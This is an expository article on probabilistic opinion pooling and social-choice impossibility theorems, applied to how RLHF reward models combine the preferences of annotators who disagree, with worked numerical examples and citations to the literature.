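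Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, defend the veto on similar grounds. They assume that everyone starts with the same probabilities and then learns something true that rules out some possibilities. A probability of zero then means that someone has correctly ruled that possibility out. Each person's probabilities for the remaining possibilities are the shared starting ones multiplied by a constant, so the geometric pool equals what a person would believe after learning everyone's evidence.

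Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, illustrate the method with two coin tosses. One person sees the first coin land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. Together they know the result is heads then tails. Geometric pooling gives that result probability one, while linear pooling gives it one third in their example. They doubt that this strongly supports the geometric rule, because other rules that keep zero probabilities at zero do equally well, including one that uses only the zeros in a colleague's opinion. Geometric pooling also requires the colleague to report a probability for every possible sequence of tosses, when it would be easier to ask what they saw.

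Outside such models, a probability near zero may come from a mistake, and *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects to averaging log odds for this reason. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so one bad source among many can't move their average far, but log odds have no limit, so one absurdly confident source can dominate. The post also disputes that the smallest number must reflect the most evidence. If one expert gives a particular sequence of 20 coin tosses about one chance in a million, as for any fair coin, and another gives it 10%, the second expert is the one claiming special knowledge.

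A commenter replied with a lottery example. Nine people put the chance that a ticket wins at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10. The average probability is about 1%, which would make the ticket look worth buying. Averaging log odds gives roughly 1 in 20 million. Another commenter applied the same numbers to whether a person will catch a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people assume the sequence is random, but the tenth has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. Here the outlier deserves most of the weight, but the numbers alone don't distinguish this case from the lottery.

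The exchange also produced a model that gives a good reason to average log odds. Forecasters watch the same process unfold, but each stops at a different, unknown time. Those who watched longest know the most and tend to have the most extreme forecasts, so averaging log odds does better because it gives extreme forecasts more influence. It beat averaging probabilities in the commenter's simulations, and Neyman reports that it usually does on real forecasts too. These results are good evidence for averaging log odds when the answer eventually becomes known, but they have little bearing on conflicts of taste.

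### Adding evidence instead of averaging it

Even in its favourable cases, geometric pooling can understate what a group knows. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two people who start with the same opinion about a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100, so together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses. The geometric pool of their opinions about the bias is what someone with the same starting opinion would believe after 50 heads in 100 tosses. This reflects the right proportion of heads but only half as many tosses, because averaging log probabilities averages the evidence instead of adding it.

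Multiplicative pooling makes the group's probability for each outcome proportional to the product of the members' probabilities, multiplied by a fixed correction. Dietrich and List derive the rule from a requirement they call individualwise Bayesianity, which says that the result should be the same whether one member learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. They prove that only multiplicative rules satisfy this requirement.

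The correction is necessary because each member's opinion already contains the shared starting opinion, or prior, and a plain product would count it n times. Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, derives the right form from Bayes' rule. If p is the shared prior, member i's evidence multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to Pᵢ/p. If the members' evidence is independent once the true outcome is fixed, the group can apply all n factors to the prior:

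P ∝ p × (P₁/p) × … × (Pₙ/p) = P₁ × … × Pₙ / p^(n−1).

The group can therefore combine its members' evidence without knowing what the evidence is, but it does need to know their prior. Dietrich asks what a group should believe if every member gives a hypothesis 70%. With two members and a prior of 50%, each has found evidence for the hypothesis, and the formula gives 84%. If the prior was 70%, neither has learned anything relevant, and the formula gives 70%. If it was 90%, both have found evidence against the hypothesis, and the formula gives 38%. Linear and geometric pooling give 70% in all three cases.

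As a rule of thumb, Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when members have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it, and multiplicative pooling when each has private information. Both rules raise each member's probabilities to a power, the member's weight, and multiply the results. They differ mainly in the sum of the weights, which is one in geometric pooling and n, the number of members, in multiplicative pooling, where each weight is one. If everyone learns the same graded evidence before a multiplicative pool, the group counts it n times, which is why the rule fails external Bayesianity in general. It doesn't fail when the evidence only excludes some outcomes, because the likelihoods are then 0 or 1 and don't change when multiplied by themselves.

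Many real cases fall between the two. Neyman describes a coin whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one toss land heads, and each raises their probability of heads on the next toss from one half to two thirds. The group's probability should also be two thirds if they saw the same toss, but 75% if they saw different tosses. In the second case, multiplying their opinions about the next toss gives 80%, which is too high because both observed tosses depend on the same unknown bias and so aren't independent even given the result of the next toss. Multiplying their opinions about the bias gives the correct 75%.

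Forecasters often compromise by using weights that sum to more than one but far less than n. This is a form of extremising, and Neyman reports that a total weight of two has worked well on real forecasts.

### What annotators share

Two annotators who compare the same replies share some information, since they read the same prompt and text, and often the same guidelines. If they differ only in how they weigh the arguments, they are close to the case that geometric pooling suits. But they may also know different things about labour markets, and most annotation forms don't ask them to exchange reasons before judging.

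Treating all their knowledge as private would be a much stronger assumption. Suppose 100 annotators each put a claim at 51% after starting from 50%. The multiplicative pool would be 98%, which would be right if their evidence were independent. If they had all read the same news article, 51% would be right. Annotators from one country have probably learned much of what they know from the same sources, so a multiplicative pool of a large group could put a false claim near 100% because of one widely shared mistake. The formula also requires their priors, which a record of choices doesn't contain.

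Neither assumption has a clear meaning when the choices express values or tastes. A shared preference isn't evidence to add up, and Dietrich intends the multiplicative rule for combining information, not for representing people fairly. Geometric pooling still gives a usable result for values, but it favours replies that nobody strongly rejects, and one person's strong rejection can nearly block a reply that everyone else wants.

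Geometric pooling is also difficult in practice because it depends heavily on how rarely an annotator would choose a reply, and rare choices are the hardest to measure. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 takes thousands of choices by the same person, yet in the table above this difference moves "it depends" from 78% to 92%. Misclicks make measurement harder still, because an annotator who would never deliberately choose "yes" but misclicks 1% of the time looks the same in the data as one who sincerely prefers it on rare occasions.

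## Impossibility theorems for pooling beliefs and preferences

Linear pooling lets a group settle each event separately, but the result depends on whether members hear news before or after they pool. Geometric pooling gives the same result either way, but it doesn't let the group settle each event separately. No formula has both advantages. The theorem that proves this is one of a family of impossibility theorems, which show that a few requirements that each look reasonable can be met together only by a dictatorship, or by no rule at all.

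### Separate events and consistent updating

According to Pennock and Wellman, Christian Genest proved in 1984 that a pooling rule is a dictatorship if it accepts every combination of opinions about three or more possible outcomes and satisfies eventwise independence, unanimity preservation and external Bayesianity.

Given the theorem that the first two requirements leave only linear pools, the rest of the proof is short. It needs one case in which every non-dictatorial linear pool violates external Bayesianity, and the running example is such a case. Give annotator 1 a weight of w and annotator 2 the rest. Ruling out "no" after pooling reweights the annotators, as before, by the probability each gave the other two replies (0.99 and 0.21). Annotator 1's weight becomes

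0.99w / (0.99w + 0.21(1 − w)).

If both annotators rule it out before pooling, the weight stays at w. The two expressions are equal only when w is 0 or 1. At w = 0.9, for example, the first is 0.977. In a larger group, we can repeat the calculation for each member in turn, letting everyone else share annotator 2's opinion. This shows that every weight must be 0 or 1.

Giving up unanimity preservation gains almost nothing. *Arithmetic Probability Pooling* (Wagner, 2014) describes the pooling rules that eventwise independence allows by itself as weighted sums of the members' opinions, possibly mixed with a fixed distribution that none of them chose. The fixed distribution does not change when the members learn something, so the mixture fails external Bayesianity too. The only exception is a group that is always certain of the same outcome, whatever its members think.

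The remaining conditions are eventwise independence and external Bayesianity, and for beliefs, eventwise independence is harder to defend. The best arguments for it are practical, whereas a group that violates external Bayesianity can lose money for certain. Dietrich's *A theory of Bayesian groups* extends this argument to information that only some members receive. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 hold their probabilities as beliefs and bet on the linear pool. They would pay 66.7 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the answer is "yes", with a refund if it is "no". Once they learn that "no" is wrong, they update, pool again and sell the ticket back for 42.3 cents, losing 24 cents even though each price looked fair to them at the time. If the answer is "no", the refund leaves everyone even, but the person betting against them can profit in that case too by placing a small side bet on "no".

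*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that external Bayesianity is unappealing when people start from different priors, and proposes a weaker version that linear pooling satisfies.

### Independence that everyone accepts

Two events are probabilistically independent if learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. (The eventwise independence of a pooling rule is a different idea.) If every member of a group thinks two events are independent, it seems natural for the group to think so too.

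Linear pooling rarely allows this. Suppose two people with weights w and 1 − w both treat events A and B as independent. They give A the probabilities a₁ and a₂, and B the probabilities b₁ and b₂. In their linear pool,

P(A and B) − P(A)P(B) = w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂).

The right-hand side is zero only if one person has all the weight or the two agree on the probability of at least one of the events. Robert Laddaga raised the problem in 1977 as an objection to averaging. Lehrer and Wagner (1983) replied that it affects far more than averaging. Carl Wagner had shown that if the group's probability for a proposition depends only on the members' probabilities for it, then, apart from degenerate rules, only a dictatorship preserves every independence the members share.

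In 1987, Genest and Wagner extended the result to rules that violate eventwise independence. They assumed that there are at least five possible outcomes and that the ratio of the group's probabilities for any two outcomes depends only on the members' probabilities for those two. Linear, geometric and multiplicative pooling all satisfy the ratio condition, and none of them preserves every independence judgment the members share unless the group simply adopts one member's probabilities.

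Geometric pooling preserves independence when the opinions concern only two events, but adding a third event can destroy it. Suppose two people agree that two coins are fair and independent, and that a lamp wired to them has a 10% chance of coming on unless both coins land heads. If both land heads, one person gives the lamp a 90% chance of coming on and the other still gives it 10%. With equal weights, the geometric pool assigns a probability of 1/6 to two heads and 4/9 to heads on each coin. Independence would require 16/81, or nearly 20%, for two heads. The pool lowers the probability of two heads because the two people disagree about what the lamp will do in that case, and this also makes the coins unfair. A linear pool would keep the coins fair and independent here, because both people have the same opinion of them.

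The weakest premise is that a group should preserve *every* independence its members accept. Someone who believes a die is fair treats "even" and "at most two" as independent because 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, although a single roll decides both. This independence results only from the particular probabilities, so a group that loses it loses no insight into how dice work. Dietrich and List would preserve only independences that reflect causal structure.

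That reply weakens the theorem but doesn't rescue geometric pooling in the lamp example, where the coins really are causally separate. Pennock and Wellman prove that if the members agree that an event is independent of some others once all the remaining events are known, geometric pooling preserves that independence. This result doesn't cover the coins, which are independent while the state of the lamp is unknown. The group could instead pool its opinions about each coin, and then its opinions about the lamp for each result of the tosses. This keeps the coins independent, but Pennock and Wellman show that essentially no rule can work piece by piece in this way and still depend only on the members' overall distributions, so the members would have to agree on a causal model first.

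### The duel

A group that has to act needs values as well as beliefs. In the standard theory of choice, a person assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and utilities to outcomes, then takes the option with the highest expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, asked whether a group could do the same under three conditions:

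- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on their values.
- If all the members have the same beliefs, the group adopts them.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

They proved that one member must then dictate the group's beliefs. In 1995, Philippe Mongin reached a similar result in Leonard Savage's framework, which derives both probabilities and utilities from a person's choices.

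*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates the problem with two men who have agreed to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing (fatally) at −5 and calling it off at 0. If each gives himself an 85% chance of winning, each expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from fighting, so both prefer the duel.

Averaging their beliefs gives each man a 50% chance of winning. Each man's expected utility is then 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, so the duel is bad for both. The Pareto principle still requires the group to prefer it.

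Changing the weights hardly helps. At the averaged belief, the group values the duel at −2 however it divides the weight between the two men's values. Even if it adopts the first man's belief outright, it must also give his values almost 98% of the weight to prefer the duel to no duel. Respecting the two men's shared preference for the duel therefore pushes the group towards adopting both the beliefs and the values of one man.

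Gilboa and colleagues blame the Pareto principle, and the example strongly supports them. The men agree only because they want opposite results and hold incompatible beliefs about what will happen, and these two disagreements cancel out. Following Mongin, Gilboa and colleagues call this spurious unanimity. They would require the group to follow its members' unanimous preference only when the members also agree on the probabilities of the relevant outcomes. Their theorem shows that, under some technical assumptions, a group meets this weaker condition exactly when its probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities and its utilities are a linear combination of their utilities. The group can therefore average both again, although ruling out dictatorship still takes an extra condition.

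Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, offer a more permissive test, based on the idea that beliefs can be wrong but tastes cannot. Unanimity counts if some single belief would justify everyone's preference, even if nobody holds that belief. The duel fails this test because the belief would have to give each man a chance of winning above 5/6, and their chances must add up to one.

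Annotators can agree in the same spurious way. Suppose a referendum is a day away, and two annotators on opposite sides compare a reply that urges everyone to vote with one that only lists the opening hours of polling stations. Each is 85% sure that high turnout would help their own side, so both choose the first reply. If they averaged their beliefs, neither would expect any advantage from turnout. The training data include both choices but not the conflicting beliefs behind them. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) has a similar example about voting rules. Supporters and opponents of an amendment all welcome a two-thirds threshold, because each side believes more than two thirds of the voters agree with it.

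*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the weaker Pareto condition is also flawed, because people may agree on a probability without having shared their evidence. The two annotators in the earlier example each moved from 50% to 90% on a claim because of separate evidence, so together they should be almost 99% sure. Suppose a gamble gains 20 if the claim is false and loses 1 if it is true. At 90%, each annotator expects to gain 1.1, so both want the gamble, and the weaker condition still applies because they agree on the probability. If they combined their evidence, each would expect to lose about 0.74.

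Allowing imprecise probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty either. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), two politicians consider the same set of probabilities possible and still reach a spurious agreement. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves another impossibility result for a class of preferences broader than expected utility.

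### Pooling probabilities and pooling rankings

The best-known impossibility theorem, published by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951, is about rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Arrow required the group to rank x above y whenever every member does. He also required the group's order of x and y to depend only on how the members order those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. He proved that only a dictatorship satisfies both conditions.

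Majority voting shows what goes wrong. Suppose three new annotators rank the replies about the minimum wage as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 3 | "yes" | "it depends" | "no" |
| Annotator 4 | "it depends" | "no" | "yes" |
| Annotator 5 | "no" | "yes" | "it depends" |

Two of the three annotators rank "yes" above "it depends", two rank "it depends" above "no", and two rank "no" above "yes". Majority voting on each pair therefore produces a cycle, which no ranking can contain.

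Probabilities can describe the same group without contradiction. Each annotator's ranking gives the event "'yes' ranks above 'it depends'" a probability of 1 or 0. The average is 2/3, as it is for the other two majority preferences. These averages are consistent because picking one of the three rankings at random produces the same probabilities.

Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, treat belief pooling and preference aggregation in one framework. They represent a yes-or-no judgement as a probability that must be 0 or 1, and a ranking as a consistent set of such judgements about pairs. In their theorems, independence and suitable versions of unanimity imply linear averaging for both probabilities and yes-or-no judgements. But a weighted average of one person's 0 and another's 1 is itself 0 or 1 only if one of them has all the weight, so the only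 linear rules for yes-or-no judgements are dictatorships.

Weaker requirements on the probabilistic side don't explain the contrast. For probabilities of rankings, Dietrich and List use a stronger unanimity condition than Arrow's, one that also covers conditional opinions. If every member could be certain that x ranks above y given that v ranks above w, the group must be able to be certain of it too. Linear pools with several influential members still satisfy this condition.

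The premise to give up, then, is that every judgement must be all or nothing. Judgements can instead come in degrees, but the degrees need an interpretation. They can be beliefs about which ranking is correct, if there is a correct one. They can also be vague preferences, but only if they fit some probability distribution over complete rankings. No such distribution fits someone who prefers "yes" to "it depends", "it depends" to "no", and "no" to "yes", each to degree 0.9. Any ranking contains at most two of these three preferences, so the degrees can't add up to more than 2, and these add up to 2.7. Dietrich and List accept that their escape from Arrow's theorem may be practical only in special contexts.

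### Graded opinions and forced choices

Dictatorship follows when the group's answer, as well as each annotator's, must be all or nothing. Annotators 3, 4 and 5 gave only yes-or-no answers, but averaging them produced a sensible group opinion because the output could take values between 0 and 1. The most important step for avoiding dictatorship is therefore to keep the share of annotators on each side instead of replacing it with the majority's choice. The theorem does not show that developers need to ask annotators for percentages instead of asking them to pick a winner.

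Graded answers also help by recording indecision within a person. Suppose three annotators each lean 60% towards "yes" over "no". If each always clicks the reply they favour, "yes" wins 100% of the comparisons, but if they report percentages, the average is 60%. Forced choices would recover the 60% only if people clicked at random in proportion to their leanings, as the Luce rule assumes, and clicked enough times.

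A theorem in Wagner's lecture shows that a version of the problem returns with rating scales. Suppose the members and the group may all use only a finite set of probabilities, such as multiples of 10%, and there are at least three outcomes. Then the only rules that pool each outcome separately are dictatorships and rules that always return the same fixed distribution. Averaging fails because the rounded probabilities may not add up to 1. For example, the average of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Rounding the halves up gives a total of 1.1, and rounding them down gives 0.9. An annotation form can still have ten steps, as long as the pooled probabilities aren't limited to those steps. Computers also store only finitely many numbers, but their rounding errors are negligible.

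### Which theorems apply to a reward model

A reward model gives each reply a number, so it always produces a ranking, possibly with ties. Arrow's theorem applies to that ranking if annotators may rank the replies in any way. Reward fitting avoids dictatorship by giving up the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks replies in the same order as the Borda count, a voting score that averages how often a reply is preferred to each of the others. Whether "yes" ranks above "it depends" can therefore depend on how often annotators prefer each to "no".

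Arrow's theorem doesn't cover everything a reward model outputs, because the gaps between scores also carry information about how often people prefer one reply to another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls Arrow-style results "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for alignment. Still, the Bradley-Terry formula can represent far fewer patterns of preference probabilities than a linear pool can. As *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out, one score per reply cannot represent a cycle of majority preferences. This includes a cycle of 2/3 majorities, which a lottery over rankings can reproduce.

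Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply if annotators' rankings are similar enough in form. Suppose everyone places the replies on the same line from "yes" through "it depends" to "no" and likes replies less the further they are from their favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences then never form a cycle, at least with an odd number of voters. Annotators 1 and 2 fit this pattern if we rank the replies by their probabilities. Annotator 5 breaks it by putting "it depends" last, perhaps because they dislike hedging. Real replies differ in length, tone, accuracy and conclusion, so a single line will rarely describe them all.

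The theorems about pure belief pooling are less restrictive. Genest's theorem doesn't apply to the fitted scores because they depend on rival replies, which violates eventwise independence. The theorem about shared independence doesn't matter in the running example, which has fewer than four possible outcomes, because two events can be independent in a non-trivial way only if there are at least four. It would matter when pooling annotators' opinions about many connected questions at once.

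Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem is harder to dismiss, even though its formal conclusion doesn't apply to a reward model, which pools choices directly and never forms separate group beliefs and values. Because it pools only choices, a reward model can't distinguish genuine unanimity from spurious unanimity, in which annotators agree on a choice only because their differences in beliefs and values offset each other, so it rewards both.

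Restricting the kinds of questions asked can help. Averaging never overrules a unanimous preference if annotators share the same values and differ only in their beliefs, because the group's expected gain from an option is then the weighted average of the members' expected gains. The same holds if they share beliefs and differ only in values. A factual question whose annotators all want accuracy comes close to the first case, and a choice between two writing styles comes close to the second. Political questions often combine both kinds of disagreement. Giving annotators the same reference material might narrow their differences in belief, but researchers can't tell from the annotators' choices alone whether it has.

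Some reward models fail to respect even genuine unanimity. A linear reward model scores a reply by a weighted sum of its features, so two replies with identical features get the same score even if every annotator prefers one of them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) lists violating the Pareto principle among the known faults of models of limited form. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) measures how serious the limitation is by finding how far replies' scores must depart from the weighted sum to satisfy the chosen voting axioms. The fault comes from the model's form, so a more flexible model could avoid it.

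Halpern (2026) warns in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model can have desirable aggregation properties while the language model trained on it lacks them.

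## What one reward model learns from annotators who disagree

Fitting one reward model to everyone's labels combines opinions in two steps. Take two replies, A and B, and let p̄ be the pooled comparison rate, meaning the share of all annotators' choices that favour A. If the reward model predicts that A wins with probability q, its average loss on this pair is

−p̄ log q − (1 − p̄) log(1 − q).

Individual annotators affect this formula only through p̄, a weighted average (linear pool) of their choice probabilities. Each annotator's weight is their share of the labels, so someone who labels twice as many comparisons counts twice as much. The loss is lowest when q equals p̄.

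q can't be set separately for each pair, though, because the reward model computes all its predictions from one score per reply. The second step is therefore to find the scores whose predictions are closest to the pooled rates, measured by the average KL divergence from the rates to the predictions.

### Two replies

When there are only two replies, one score gap can match any pooled rate strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose seven annotators always choose "yes" over "no" and three always choose "no". The pooled rate for "yes" is 70%, and the fitted gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Ten annotators who each choose "yes" 70% of the time produce the same gap.

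The prediction of 70% is correct for both groups, but as with any linear pool, it shows how much doubt there is without showing where the doubt comes from. In the first group, everyone would repeat their answer if asked again, while people in the second group would match their own earlier answer only 58% of the time.

Pooling choices also differs from averaging the annotators' own scores. Suppose the seven supporters choose "yes" 99% of the time and the three opponents choose it 1% of the time. Their score gaps are 4.60 and −4.60, which average 1.84 across the ten annotators and would predict that "yes" wins 86% of comparisons. But disagreement lowers the pooled rate to 69.6%, so the fitted gap is only 0.83.

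### Keeping only the majority's choice

Some developers collect several labels for each comparison but train only on the majority's choice. Halpern reports that many prominent systems were trained this way. If the same ten annotators judge the pair, the majority label is always "yes", and the reward model is trained without the votes of the three who disagreed. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' rewards grows, so the gap widens until regularisation stops it or training ends.

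Smaller panels produce a weaker version of the same effect. Suppose each comparison goes to a new panel drawn at random from a large population in which 70% favour "yes". With panels of three, 78% of the majority labels favour "yes". With panels of nine, 90% do, and the fitted gap is 2.21, compared with 0.85 when a single annotator labels each comparison.

In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) analyzed a simple model in which each item has m labels. Training on all the labels recovers the correct scale of the scores if the model of the annotators' noise is right, while training on only each item's majority label inflates the scale by roughly the square root of m. In their experiments on two real datasets and one partly simulated one, the models trained on majority labels were poorly calibrated and made more classification errors than those trained on all the labels.

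Their theory does give one reason to use majority labels. If the assumed formula for the noise is wrong, collecting more labels per item eventually stops improving the all-label model's estimate of which answer is better, whereas the majority-label model keeps improving. This advantage assumes that all the annotators apply the same underlying rule and differ only through independent noise, so that a majority vote removes mistakes. If 30% of annotators consistently prefer something different, the vote removes their preferences too.

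### Three replies

When a third reply is added, the fitted scores differ from both standard pools. If annotators 1 and 2 supply equal numbers of labels, the pooled rate of "yes" over "it depends" is 42.3%, as in the discussion of linear pooling. The rate of "no" over "it depends" is the same, and "yes" and "no" are each preferred in half of their comparisons with each other.

One set of scores matches all three rates exactly. If "it depends" is set to zero, "yes" and "no" each score −0.31. To compare this with the earlier pools, we can calculate how often a single person with these scores would pick each reply when offered all three. Under the Luce rule, those shares are proportional to e^score.

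| | "yes" | "it depends" | "no" | Predicted rate of "yes" over "it depends" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 66.7% |
| Fitted scores | 0.297 | 0.406 | 0.297 | 42.3% |
| Geometric pool | 0.235 | 0.529 | 0.235 | 30.8% |

The fitted shares differ from the linear pool because a pairwise form shows only two replies, which always rules out the third before averaging. This is another case of linear pooling failing external Bayesianity, since the result depends on whether restricting or averaging comes first.

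The reward model can therefore be perfectly calibrated on pairs and still poorly predict choices among more than two replies. A randomly chosen annotator would pick "it depends" from all three replies 20% of the time, but the fitted scores imply 41%. The error arises because the annotators compared replies in pairs. If they had picked a favourite from all three, scores fitted to those picks with the Luce rule would have reproduced the linear pool.

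Compared with the linear pool, the fit moves much of the probability from the two disputed replies to the one that both annotators find tolerable. It doesn't make the group look more certain than it is, since the fitted shares have 1.57 bits of entropy, compared with 1.52 for the linear pool and a maximum of 1.58.

### When no single score fits

The exact fit in this example depends on the equal split of labels between annotators. If annotator 1 supplied 70% of the labels, "yes" would beat "it depends" 57.3% of the time, "it depends" would beat "no" 72.7% of the time, and "yes" would beat "no" 69.5% of the time. In log odds, the first two leads are 0.29 and 0.98. With a single score per answer, the lead of "yes" over "no" would have to be their sum, 1.27, but the actual log odds are 0.82. The best-fitting scores predict 54.0%, 69.5% and 72.8% for the three comparisons, in the same order,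 and each prediction is about three percentage points off.

The general test for whether exact Bradley-Terry scores exist is to add the log odds around each loop of answers, such as from "yes" to "it depends" to "no" and back to "yes". Score differences cancel around a loop, so every sum must be zero if the scores exist. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves the converse, that exact scores exist whenever every sum is zero. Passing the test doesn't show that the scores reflect considered judgements, because a habitual preference for short answers or familiar formats can also fit the formula perfectly.

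Averaged log odds would always pass the test. Each annotator's log odds are differences between their own scores, so the averages are differences between the average scores. Averaging probabilities doesn't preserve this property, because the conversion from log odds to probabilities is nonlinear. Pooled choices can therefore fail the test even when every annotator follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as annotators 1 and 2 do.

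In the 70–30 example, the scores still rank the replies in the order that majorities prefer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of cases. In some, as in this example, a reward can represent the majority's ranking, but the Bradley-Terry formula can't match the rates. In others, majority preferences form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with them all.

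Annotators 3, 4 and 5, from the discussion of Arrow's theorem, form such a cycle, with a two-thirds majority at each step. Each step adds ln 2 to the loop, for a total of 3 ln 2, or 2.08. By symmetry, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the reward model predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would if the annotators had no preferences.

The cycle can occur even if the annotators aren't perfectly consistent. If each followed the Luce rule and favoured each reply over the next in their ranking by ten to one, the cycle would remain, with majorities of 61%.

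*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* measures what such patterns cost. A reward model first turns each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then computes the score from that list, so replies with the same embedding get the same score. Let p̃ be the pooled rate averaged over all the pairs that the embedding can't distinguish, and let q be the reward model's prediction. The loss above the lowest level that any predictor could reach is then

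average KL(p̄ ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ q).

The first term, the embedding loss, measures the information lost by treating different replies as the same. The second, the agreement cost, measures the information lost by forcing the remaining rates to fit one score. In the 2/3 cycle, an embedding that represents all three replies identically gives an embedding loss of 0.08 bits per comparison and no agreement cost. An embedding that separates them gives no embedding loss but an agreement cost of 0.08 bits per comparison, because a single score can't represent the cycle.

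The same work reports experiments on simulated preferences and on real ones about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies. As the embeddings became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A perfectly fitted score could ignore the extra detail, so any rise in the total must come from imperfect fitting. Separating the two terms is still useful to a developer, because a better embedding can reduce only the embedding loss.

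### The scores follow the Borda count

The scores can't always match the pooled rates, but they rank replies by Borda count, which is a reply's average win rate against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this assuming unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each reply's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. This is because raising a reply's score slightly changes the loss in proportion to the difference between the two rates. A reply's predicted rate rises with its score, so the reply with the higher actual rate must have the higher score. Halpern traces the underlying equation to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

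In the running example with equal weights, "it depends" has an average win rate of 57.7%, while "yes" and "no" each have 46.1%. The Borda count favours replies that do fairly well against everything else, even if few people rank them first. Halpern says this rewards breadth of acceptance, and notes the standard criticism that the method favours bland options over distinctive ones.

The Borda count can also contradict a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green and green above blue, while three rank blue above red and red above green. Across all pairwise comparisons, red wins 7 times, blue 6 and green 2. Three of the five people rank blue first, but a reward model fitted to these choices predicts that 58% prefer red to blue.

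Without green, blue would score higher than red. Green helps red because everyone prefers red to green, but only three people prefer blue to green. Duplicates of an option can also change the result. If there were four indistinguishable shades of blue instead of one, each would score above red, because each ties with the other shades while red usually loses to them.

Near-duplicates are common among a language model's sampled replies. Halpern describes a correction that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours. The correction makes the scores robust to near-duplicates, but someone has to decide which replies count as close.

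The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the colour example, the three people who prefer blue could claim to like green better than red. Red's wins would fall to 4 and green's would rise to 5, leaving blue first with 6.

Some results are more favourable to the usual method. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities under assumptions they consider mild. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes the key assumption as having a single evaluator for each comparison. Datasets with one label per pair fit this assumption, but the recorded majority on each pair is then one person's choice, which may differ from what most annotators would have chosen.

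*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds that linear reward models can contradict the majority's preference between two options, even when every pair has the same number of comparisons.

According to Halpern, training on majority labels makes the scores follow the Copeland rule instead of the Borda count. The Copeland rule ranks replies by how many others they beat in majority contests. If large panels with equal numbers of people like annotators 1 and 2 judged every pair in the running example, "it depends" would win both its contests by 57.7% to 42.3%. The majority labels would record both wins as certain, so the share that the scores imply for "it depends" would approach 100% as training continued.

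### Choices do not reveal average benefit

Instead of counting wins, one could choose the reply that benefits people most on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on college admissions to show how the two methods can conflict. The company asks its customers which replies are more helpful, including whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but low-income students can miss information they need to afford college.

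Suppose 80% of customers each lose one unit of benefit when a reply mentions the grant, and the other 20% each gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 3.2 units, but replies that mention it win only 20% of comparisons, so the reward model gives them the lower score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the scores and average benefit rank replies in the same order under certain conditions on how each person's benefit from a reply deviates from the average. These deviations must be independent from one reply to another and have the same distribution for every reply, along with a mild technical requirement. Ordinary random error in people's judgements might satisfy these conditions. The grant example doesn't, because people differ far more about grant information than about the alternative.

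A reward model can fail to rank replies by average benefit even when every majority preference agrees with the averages. In another of the paper's examples, reply A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, reply B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and reply C is worth 2 to everyone. The average values are 6, 2.8 and 2, and majorities also prefer A to B and C, and B to C. But 90% of people prefer B to C, which gives B the highest Borda count, so the reward model ranks B above A.

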